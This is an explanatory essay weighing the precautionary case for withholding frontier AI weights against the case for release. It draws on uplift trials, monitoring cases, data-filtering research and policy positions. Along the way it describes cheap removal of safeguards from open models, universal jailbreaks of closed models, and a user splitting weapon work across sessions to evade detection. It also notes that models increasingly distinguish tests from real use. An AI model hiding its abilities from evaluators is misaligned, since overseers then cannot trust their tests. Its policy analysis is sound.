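# Precaution and Open-Weight Frontier AI: The Case for Withholding Weights and the Objection That Restriction Carries Catastrophic Risks Too

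## Open weights, thin evidence and the precautionary principle

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Meta in the United States have released capable models this way. Other developers keep the weights private and let people use their models only through a service that the developer controls. These are called closed models, and they include Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

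The dispute over open weights is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Some people hold that developers should withhold the weights of these models even without proof that a release would cause a catastrophe, because nobody can undo a release. Others reply that leaving the best AI in a few hands could also end in catastrophe, and that a cautious person has to consider both dangers.

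The underlying disagreement between the two camps is about what a developer or government should do by default with a model's weights when the evidence does not settle whether release is dangerous. The evidence is currently unsettled, so the default matters a great deal.

### What publishing the weights changes

The models in question are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A weight is the strength of one connection. Developers train a network by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. After training, the model's billions of weights hold what it has learned. Training is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions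 of dollars. The report is a survey of the science that governments asked for after a 2023 summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers.

Someone who has a model's weights can do things that a customer of a service cannot. They can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they ask it. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, to suit it to a language with few speakers or to writing medical notes. They can study how it works internally. They can also remove its refusals, which takes little time or money. A licence may forbid some of this, but it does not stop people who are willing to break it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly adapted although Meta's terms prohibited it.

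People often call open-weight models "open source", but most are not, because their developers withhold the training code and data that an open-source release would normally include. The difference matters little for catastrophic misuse, since the weights are what a person needs to run and alter the model.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can still offer outsiders an app, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, or even a way for customers to fine-tune it on the developer's own machines. Each request passes through a point that the developer controls, where it can add safeguards such as filters, monitoring and account bans to the refusals it has trained into the model. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, it banned the accounts and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are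 more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that this was possible partly because the model was closed.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how much can depend on that control. Both products run on the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for the general public. Its filters detect requests in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, and in Anthropic's apps they pass such requests to an older, less capable model. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. This sort of arrangement, in which vetted people get deeper access to a closed model, is usually called structured access. If Anthropic had published the weights, everyone who downloaded them would have had Mythos 5.

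Publication is also permanent. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. But copies that people have already downloaded remain, and a determined person can find one. Flaws are harder to fix for the same reason. The operator of a service can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of an open model can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

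None of this makes open weights a bad idea in general, but whether to release them is harder to decide for strong models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which is largely about the dangers, calls such models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credits them with reducing market concentration. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

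### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm the release adds to what people could already do with other models, tools and sources. Suppose a developer publishes a model that will explain how to open a common kind of padlock. Burglars could use the explanation, but if library books, videos and models that people have already downloaded explain it equally well, the marginal risk is about zero. If the model could instead coach a beginner through opening a vault lock that only a few specialists know how to open, the marginal risk would be large.

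This is a sensible thing to care about, and much of the argument for openness depends on it. It is also hard to pin down, for two reasons.

How big a step a new model seems to be depends on what it is compared with. It may look like a big step next to a search engine but a small one next to the previous year's best open model. Whether closed models belong in the comparison depends on how well their safeguards hold, because a working filter keeps a capability from people who would misuse it.

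The other reason, which Bengio and colleagues stress, is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new model raises the burglar's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little. Yet after seven releases his chance has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though no single decision looked reckless on its own.

### Two results about biology

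The most discussed catastrophic risk from open weights is help with biological weapons. Two examples from 2026 show what people mean when they call the evidence thin.

The earlier one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the stages of a sensitive procedure. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with the safety filters switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

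A gap of one person doesn't show which group did better, and the low success rates are the main problem with the trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's rate of success on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI cut success by about a quarter, and the high end that it more than doubled it. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. "No significant difference" is a correct summary of the main result, but the trial did not show that there was no difference.

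Four months later, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", where uplift means help beyond what they would otherwise have. Anthropic has a formal threshold for models that could replace the scarce top experts now needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It judged that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, but said the judgment was much less clear than for its earlier models.

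The statement is based on automated tests and some small exercises with experts. In the most striking exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists knew the field and three did not. Two of the teams whose biologist did not know the field beat all three teams whose biologist did, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 72 working days on average without AI. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model can cancel out a specialist's advantage. That may be right, but there were only three teams on each side and, as Anthropic describes the exercise, every team had the model, so the result could be due to luck. In a separate exercise on harmful scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan free of critical gaps. Anthropic also says that it could not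 check in practice whether the model's biological designs would work.

The two results differ in more than their dates, so they don't show a trend from AI being of little use in 2025 to being dangerous in 2026. Hong and colleagues tested beginners doing physical work in a laboratory that was already equipped for them. Anthropic mostly tested trained people planning on paper, and its warning is about actors with money and staff. Both results would be right if a model were nearly useless to a lone beginner but a real help to a funded team, which is possible.

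Neither result is much evidence about the risk of an open release today. The models in the trial are more than a year old and came from closed laboratories, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case at the frontier. Mythos 5 is newer, but its weights are not public and only vetted users can use it without the filters. A closer example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which by the company's own account still trails the top closed models but matches or beats some of them at particular tasks. To measure the marginal risk of publishing such a model, someone would have to strip its safeguards, give it to people of a stated level of skill, and compare them with similar people who had last year's open models. Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had none, so they did not measure that marginal risk.

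The relevance of Anthropic's finding to open weights depends on a forecast. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models trail closed ones by less than a year. If that gap persists, a model with the abilities of Mythos 5 will be available for download fairly soon. But the gap might change, and performance on general benchmarks might be a poor guide to this particular ability.

### The evidence dilemma

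Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The trial illustrates the timing problem. During its eight weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and Hong and colleagues added both to the AI group's options partway through. They published in February 2026, and by June Anthropic had a model that it described in quite different terms. Even without delays, recruiting 153 people, supervising them for two months and analysing the results properly takes longer than the gap between models.

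More testing does not remove the difficulty, because tests can overstate or understate a model's dangerous abilities. Models that do very well on written biology questions gave beginners modest help at best in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their statement of the dilemma favours neither side. For open weights, acting early would mean withholding a model that was in fact harmless from the researchers, small companies and poorer countries that would have used it, while waiting too long would mean learning what a model can do only after copies are already out.

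### What the precautionary principle requires

Regulators faced this problem long before AI. For years they did little about asbestos because nobody had established that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was too late for many people who had breathed it in. The precautionary principle grew out of cases like that. It is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify preventive action before science has established the harm. The two most quoted statements of it date from the 1990s.

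Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A later formulation came out of the 1998 Wingspread Conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe set out to define the precautionary principle. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures should be taken even if some of the causes and effects remain unproven, and that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

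The Rio text is weaker than the Wingspread text. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the Rio text only rules out an excuse. A government that accepted it for AI could not defend inaction on open weights by saying that the danger was unproven, but it could still decline to act for other reasons, such as the cost of the available measures. The Wingspread text calls for measures and shifts the burden of proof, so a developer who could not make the case for safety would have to withhold the weights. But the Wingspread group also wanted decision makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing, which opponents of restriction can cite in their favor. Both texts are about the environment and health, so anyone who applies them to software has to justify the extension.

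Philosophers have several complaints about the principle, among them that it is too vague to guide anyone. Part of the vagueness goes away once its parts are separate. Every version has the same three slots: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what remedy then follows. A version is only a usable rule once someone has filled all three. For open weights, a person inclined to restriction and a person inclined to release might fill them like this:

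- **The withholding rule.** If a model might help someone kill very large numbers of people, and testing cannot rule this out, then the developer keeps the weights until there is credible evidence that the danger is under control.
- **The release rule.** If publishing a model would add seriously to what people can already do, and studies have shown that it would, then the developer or the government takes the narrowest measure that deals with the problem. Otherwise the developer is free to publish.

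Both rules are simplified, but people do hold positions close to them. Özcan and colleagues write that developers should open advanced models only if there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". A July 2026 letter from more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is close to the other rule. It granted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them.

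The two rules give opposite answers for an open model that someone has good reason to think is about as capable as Mythos 5. Under the withholding rule, Anthropic's statement is enough to keep the model's weights back. The trial cannot change that, because its interval reaches up to 2.62, for beginners using older models, and so rules out very little. Under the release rule, the statement is not enough, because it rests on paper exercises and does not address what the release would add to models already in circulation. The trial doesn't meet the standard either, so the developer may publish the weights. People applying different rules can accept all the same findings and still disagree, because the rules require different amounts of evidence to justify withholding, and that difference decides the matter when studies are missing or weak.

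Someone has to decide which harms go in the harm slot. The withholding rule as written counts only deaths from misuse. The 70 companies argue that open models also "broaden defensive capability", since defenders need tools comparable to those of their attackers. If that is true, restriction also causes deaths, and those belong in the slot as much as deaths from misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Better evidence could in principle narrow this factual dispute. Someone who thinks it could be catastrophic for a few firms or governments alone to control the most capable AI will want that danger in the slot too, and may then find that the rule counts against withholding.

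Permanently withholding the weights is the strongest remedy, but the UK AI Security Institute lists others that a developer could combine. The developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. It could give auditors full access before release, so that they can fine-tune the model for harm and see how bad the result is. It could also release the model to progressively larger groups and watch what each does with it. The institute warns that no current method offers a hard guarantee. Still, a person could accept everything in the withholding rule about harm and evidence and think that an audit and a staged release were enough. That person would be much closer to the open camp than their views on harm and evidence suggest.

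## The case for withholding weights before harm is proven

People were arguing for keeping some weights private before any model looked dangerous enough to need it. They word the argument in different ways, but it usually runs like this:

1. A capable enough model could help someone cause a catastrophe.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
3. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards cheaply.
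4. Nobody can monitor what those people do with the model.
5. One developer's decision to publish binds everyone, including people who would have decided differently.
6. So proof of the danger that arrives after the release arrives too late.

Steps 1 to 5 are claims about the world. Together they imply step 6, that a developer has to decide before publishing whether to release the weights. A developer could accept all six steps, judge the chance of a catastrophe to be one in a billion, and consistently publish. The case for withholding therefore also needs a limit on how much doubt about a model's safety is acceptable. One way to set that limit is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Advocates of withholding mostly set it by specifying who has to show what before a release.

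### What supports each premise

The claim about catastrophe has the weakest support, partly because for most of its history it was about models that did not exist yet. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the argument early and thoroughly in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They worried about models that could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they cited a definition of extreme harm that mentions tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of this, and they did not claim that any existing model was too risky to publish. Anthropic's 2026 statement about Mythos 5 makes the premise more plausible, but it is about a closed model, and no open model has yet caused a catastrophe. There is decent evidence that one could, but not much evidence about how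 likely that is.

Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable" models and deliberately avoided the word "frontier", because the frontier moves. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not become harmless when a better model comes out, so on their view a developer should still be careful with it.

Few people dispute that nobody can recall published weights. Seger and colleagues add that even a good fix may not spread. Users want to install ordinary software updates because they usually make the software work better. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

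The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, raised a related problem when the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open weights. MIRI (2024) pointed out that a model's abilities can grow after release, as people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to tools or train it further. A model could pass every test on the day it comes out and become dangerous a year later, when copies are already in circulation.

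Released weights cannot be recalled, but the danger they pose need not be permanent, because defences can improve. Seger and colleagues say only that some models will be too risky to open "at least initially".

There is strong evidence that people can remove the safeguards now in use. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current tamper-resistance methods within minutes. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. Some developers release models with few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of SaferAI's offensive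 hacking and dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Claude's example may make closed models look safer than they typically are. The same article reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that defeat a model's refusals of all kinds, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both closed. Their developers can patch these jailbreaks, which is a real advantage, but until they do, a closed model's safeguards may do little to stop someone who knows one.

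One developer's decision to publish weights binds everyone, because a file published in one country soon reaches the rest. The problem grows with the number of developers, since the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Suppose ten developers have similar models that are in fact too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

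The same sum weakens the case for a single developer to hold back, because its restraint may only delay release until someone else publishes. MIRI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed closed ones by about two years, and it expected the weights of powerful models to become widely available, especially without regulation. Step 5 is therefore a better argument for a rule that covers every developer than for voluntary caution by one of them.

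### What monitoring can catch

How much step 4 matters depends on how much monitoring achieves where it is possible. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud, weapons software and biology. Anthropic picked them as its most notable cases and says they are not typical misuse.

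Five of the cases concern research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the users bypassed regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their work. Some of it may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the users as researchers doing advanced work with potential dual uses, which doesn't imply that they wanted a weapon. Anthropic banned their accounts anyway and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

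If they had used a downloaded model, no developer could have caught them, so the cases are good evidence for step 4. They are also a small part of a much larger effort. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for all kinds of rule violations.

It is harder to say how much harm the monitoring prevented. Anthropic can count the accounts it caught but not the ones it missed, and it has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. Its own cases also include some failures. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the project's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without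 success, and by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that did not need Claude.

Another case shows the limits of monitoring when good open models are available. A user in China, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and at one point set the software's default targets to sites in Taiwan. The user had connected the software to a second model, which ran on a private network. Anthropic could ban the user's Claude account but could not cut off access to the second model.

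Only one case of misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, and in that case someone was copying a model's abilities. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful hacking. That may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 only came out in June 2026, so people had much less time to misuse it.

### From a warning to a testing rule

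The people who make this argument have asked for different things. Seger and colleagues wanted a risk assessment before every release of a highly capable model, with testers free to modify the model as an attacker would. If the assessment found a serious threat that the benefits did not outweigh, they wanted the developer, by default, to look for another way to share the model. They thought governments might have to enforce this with licences, liability or fines.

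Seger and colleagues also argued that withholding weights sacrifices less than people think, because much of the benefit of openness is available in other ways. A developer can give outside researchers structured access, and people can benefit from a model without running it themselves. One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. A few trusted people could run it in a controlled setting, and everyone who needed the resulting medicines could still have them. The argument is convincing for medicines but less so for other benefits. A company that wants to adapt a model to its own business needs the model itself, and Seger and colleagues admitted that the alternatives have shortcomings.

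MIRI wanted a stricter precedent, under which developers release weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. Its main reason was that developers "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public". MIRI accepted that the models of early 2024 probably did not pose such risks, and it considered the value of open models to safety researchers an important reason to make those models more open.

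For stronger models, however, this standard may be impossible to meet. MIRI says a model may count as safe to release if skilled testers cannot get meaningful help from it with dangerous tasks and have good reason to think they have drawn out its full abilities. But it also says nobody can currently know the true limits of a model's abilities. If both claims are right, developers can be confident only about models that are obviously too weak to help with dangerous tasks. The rule would then effectively ban the release of any model strong enough to raise a doubt, at least until testing improves. A supporter of MIRI would probably consider that the right result, but it means the rule's effect depends mostly on how much confidence a regulator demands.

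By July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, officials in Washington were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The letter from more than 70 companies was a response to this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business.

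Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he says that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that risk. His second worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their developers did not intend. He covers steps 2 to 4 in a single sentence, saying that open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. But he thinks that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about this, since the people planning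 attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's stronger model. And all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. He speaks favorably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says that whether open weights add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

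Amodei's default is milder than MIRI's. MIRI would withhold a strong model until it is shown to be safe, while Amodei would have it tested and then act on the result. That works well if the result is clear, but a result as inconclusive as the trial of novices would bring back the original problem. Amodei does not say in the main text of the post what should happen to an open model with such a result, so a regulator who adopted his proposal would still have to choose a default for unclear cases.

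These positions are easier to compare by the kind of restriction that each would accept:

| Restriction | What it means | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The government outlaws open-weight models, or the use of some of them, as a category | Some US officials reportedly considered a partial version. Neither MIRI nor Seger and colleagues propose it, and Amodei rejects it |
| Capability threshold | Developers keep the weights of any model that can give meaningful help with mass harm | MIRI; Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, according to The Next Web; Seger and colleagues, where the risks outweigh the benefits |
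| Test first | Every sufficiently capable model goes through safety tests, and the decision waits for the results | Amodei, in the post for Anthropic; Seger and colleagues |
| Staged release | The developer widens access step by step and watches for misuse before publishing the weights | Seger and colleagues; the UK AI Security Institute lists it as one option |

The positions in the rows are compatible, and Seger and colleagues support three of them. OpenAI is harder to place. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, without explaining how the framework would work. Within days, OpenAI had signed the letter against restrictions.

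Someone can also accept most of the numbered steps and not want any of these restrictions yet. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), a forum post, argues that people can easily remove the guardrails of open models, that nobody can monitor how people use them, and that bad actors have access by default. Its author nevertheless does not support regulating open-source AI today, and hopes to use the remaining time to look for alternatives. The author fears that if dangerous models do spread, the only defence will be something like worldwide surveillance of the people who use them. An advocate of withholding could use that fear to argue for acting earlier, since controlling a few developers is less intrusive than controlling everyone with a computer.

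### Whether the supporting measures amount to a ban

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, on the technology-policy site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) doubts that Amodei's proposals are as moderate as Amodei said. He argues that Anthropic would permit open models while outlawing the conditions that make good ones possible.

Masnick's best argument is about distillation. If mandatory tests catch dangerous capabilities, they catch them however the developer produced them, so he says a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hobble cheaper competitors. He accepts that there are legitimate reasons for the tests, but expects a legal requirement to become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. He also thinks vetting technologies in advance has a poor record, and that the American habit of allowing a technology and dealing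 with the abuses afterwards has worked better.

Amodei proposes the crackdown on distillation mainly to stop an authoritarian state from catching up with the United States. A safety test does not help with that, since a government could train a model in secret and give it directly to its army. So Masnick is wrong that the measure has no security rationale, but he is right about its effect on open models. Amodei himself writes that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, and that many of these companies publish the weights. If the crackdown worked, there would be fewer good open models.

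The exemption for less capable models addresses concerns about the cost of testing, since a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic more broadly of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) counters that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, although an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear.

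The case for withholding itself creates a more serious difficulty for testing than the cost of the tests. Suppose a regulator tests a closed model and an open model with identical abilities, such as Fable 5 and an open release of the same weights. It is fair to test the closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, and the open model without safeguards, since people can strip them out. The closed model may then pass and the open one fail, even though the rule treats both alike. Above some level of ability, equal testing could therefore keep nearly all open models off the market. Someone who accepts the numbered steps will think a good test should do this. Masnick could fairly call it a ban above a threshold, and supporters of testing would do better to admit that and defend the threshold.

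### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

That conclusion assumes that the model already has the dangerous ability beneath its safeguards. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how well this works.

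They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). One model saw all of the data. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A quick search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a long list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which was a little over 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and put back those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

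O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is not dangerous in itself but is related to work on weapons. A model can beat chance on these questions without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone, and ran a second, harder version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

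The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues consider this a more than tenfold improvement.

This is a good result, and it weakens step 3 for one subject in small models. However, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could do far more. An attacker can also get around the filtering more easily by supplying documents. When the team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. A separate technique, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, helped with this problem. But no defence the team tried worked against an attacker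 who combined retraining with supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents could read them, so the model may not be adding much. That is reasonable for a small model that looks up facts but less reassuring for a strong one, because, as MIRI noted, an AI system can combine information in ways that a search engine cannot and fit the explanation to the user. The questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out a project. A frontier model might also work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it was allowed to learn, and nobody can settle whether it would by studying models of this size.

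Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including people with good uses for it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method meant to avoid this. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, the method gives a model a removable compartment for each category of dual-use knowledge, and updates only that compartment when the model learns from data in the category. The developer can later switch the compartment off. Roland and colleagues found evidence that one model trained this way can stand in for several models, each trained with a different category of data filtered out. They tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

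A developer could use this method to publish a model without its sensitive compartments and keep the complete version for vetted users. Amodei mentions the research as a promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio is more enthusiastic, and its newsletter promotes building the world's most capable open model in America, with the dangerous capabilities removed before release. The newsletter also says the removed knowledge stayed out when attackers tried to train it back in. But AE Studio's partner, Anthropic, calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in any of its products, and says it is not sure it ever will.

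If either method held up in a frontier model against retraining and supplied documents together, the case for withholding that model over biological risks would be much weaker. Hacking will probably be harder to prevent this way. O'Brien and colleagues think their approach can work in other fields, but the skills a model needs to break into a computer system overlap heavily with those it needs to write and repair ordinary software, and few developers would want a model without the latter.

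## The case for release unless serious harm is shown

Data filtering and removable compartments can make release acceptable to people who would otherwise withhold the weights. Ben Brooks, who writes on AI policy, thinks withholding is the wrong default. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means.

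When Brooks wrote this in August 2025, OpenAI had just released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years, followed two days later by GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". Brooks thought the companies were settling on an unspoken rule that open models may follow the frontier but not reach it. Everyone else would then have to rent the best AI from a few companies, and he doesn't think unproven risks justify that.

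### What Brooks would require

Brooks treats restriction as a last resort. Before restricting a model, a government would have to show that the danger outweighs the model's benefits, that less burdensome measures would not deal with it, and that the evidence for the danger meets a minimum level of confidence.

The requirement about cheaper measures exists because an attacker needs more than a model. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and money, so Brooks wants prevention to be shared. Synthetic-biology companies can control what they supply, financial firms can block payments, and security companies can fix software flaws. The argument is convincing for physical weapons, and it fits the trial of novices, in which most people with unfiltered AI still failed in the laboratory. It is less convincing for hacking, where an attacker may need little besides a computer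 and defenders have to install each fix before someone exploits the flaw. Controls on suppliers are also less effective against a well-funded group that can set up a respectable-looking company.

The requirement about confidence is more unusual. Brooks calls risk a product of the probability of harm, its consequences and the confidence of those estimates. Taken literally, this is a mistake. Suppose half of the experts think a release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the other half think it has no chance. Someone who finds both halves equally credible should put the chance at 1% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0%). That figure already includes the doubt, so reducing it because the experts disagree would count the doubt twice. An uncertain estimate can also be too low as easily as too high.

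Brooks has a better argument if the state should be confident of harm before it uses its power. Frightening forecasts about a new technology are easy to produce and hard to disprove, while the downsides of a ban begin at once. For similar reasons, courts demand strong evidence before they punish anyone. Brooks points out that people would want solid proof of harm before they let a government restrict speech, food, electricity or the web. However, a regulator deciding about a release has to judge something that has not happened yet, while a court usually judges a past event that has left evidence.

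Brooks favours release by default but would accept some oversight. If necessary, he writes, governments could require frontier developers to get a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document a decision that takes account of known and foreseeable risks. He compares this with practice in healthcare, transport and the nuclear industry. But regulators in those industries can often refuse permission, so the comparison supports stronger oversight than he proposes. Under his proposal the developer would still decide, and an evaluator with worrying but inconclusive results could not stop the release.

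This puts Brooks close to Amodei, who also wants testing first. But Brooks would let the developer publish after an unclear result, and Amodei takes no position on that in the post.

Some other supporters of open models would make release depend on the results of risk evaluations. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, but only after the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

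Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open models, has also accepted part of the case for caution. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), its joint project with the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that developers should set more conservative triggers for open models in tests before release, because they lose most of their controls afterwards. The framework would apply this only to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, so it is too early to say how much the framework will change what the company releases.

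### A six-step test for claims about open models

A government that adopted Brooks's default would need a way to tell whether an open model adds to a danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had proposed one eighteen months earlier. Their group included academics as well as people from Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models. They turned marginal risk into six steps that any claim about misuse should go through, and tried the steps on two kinds of misuse:

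| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
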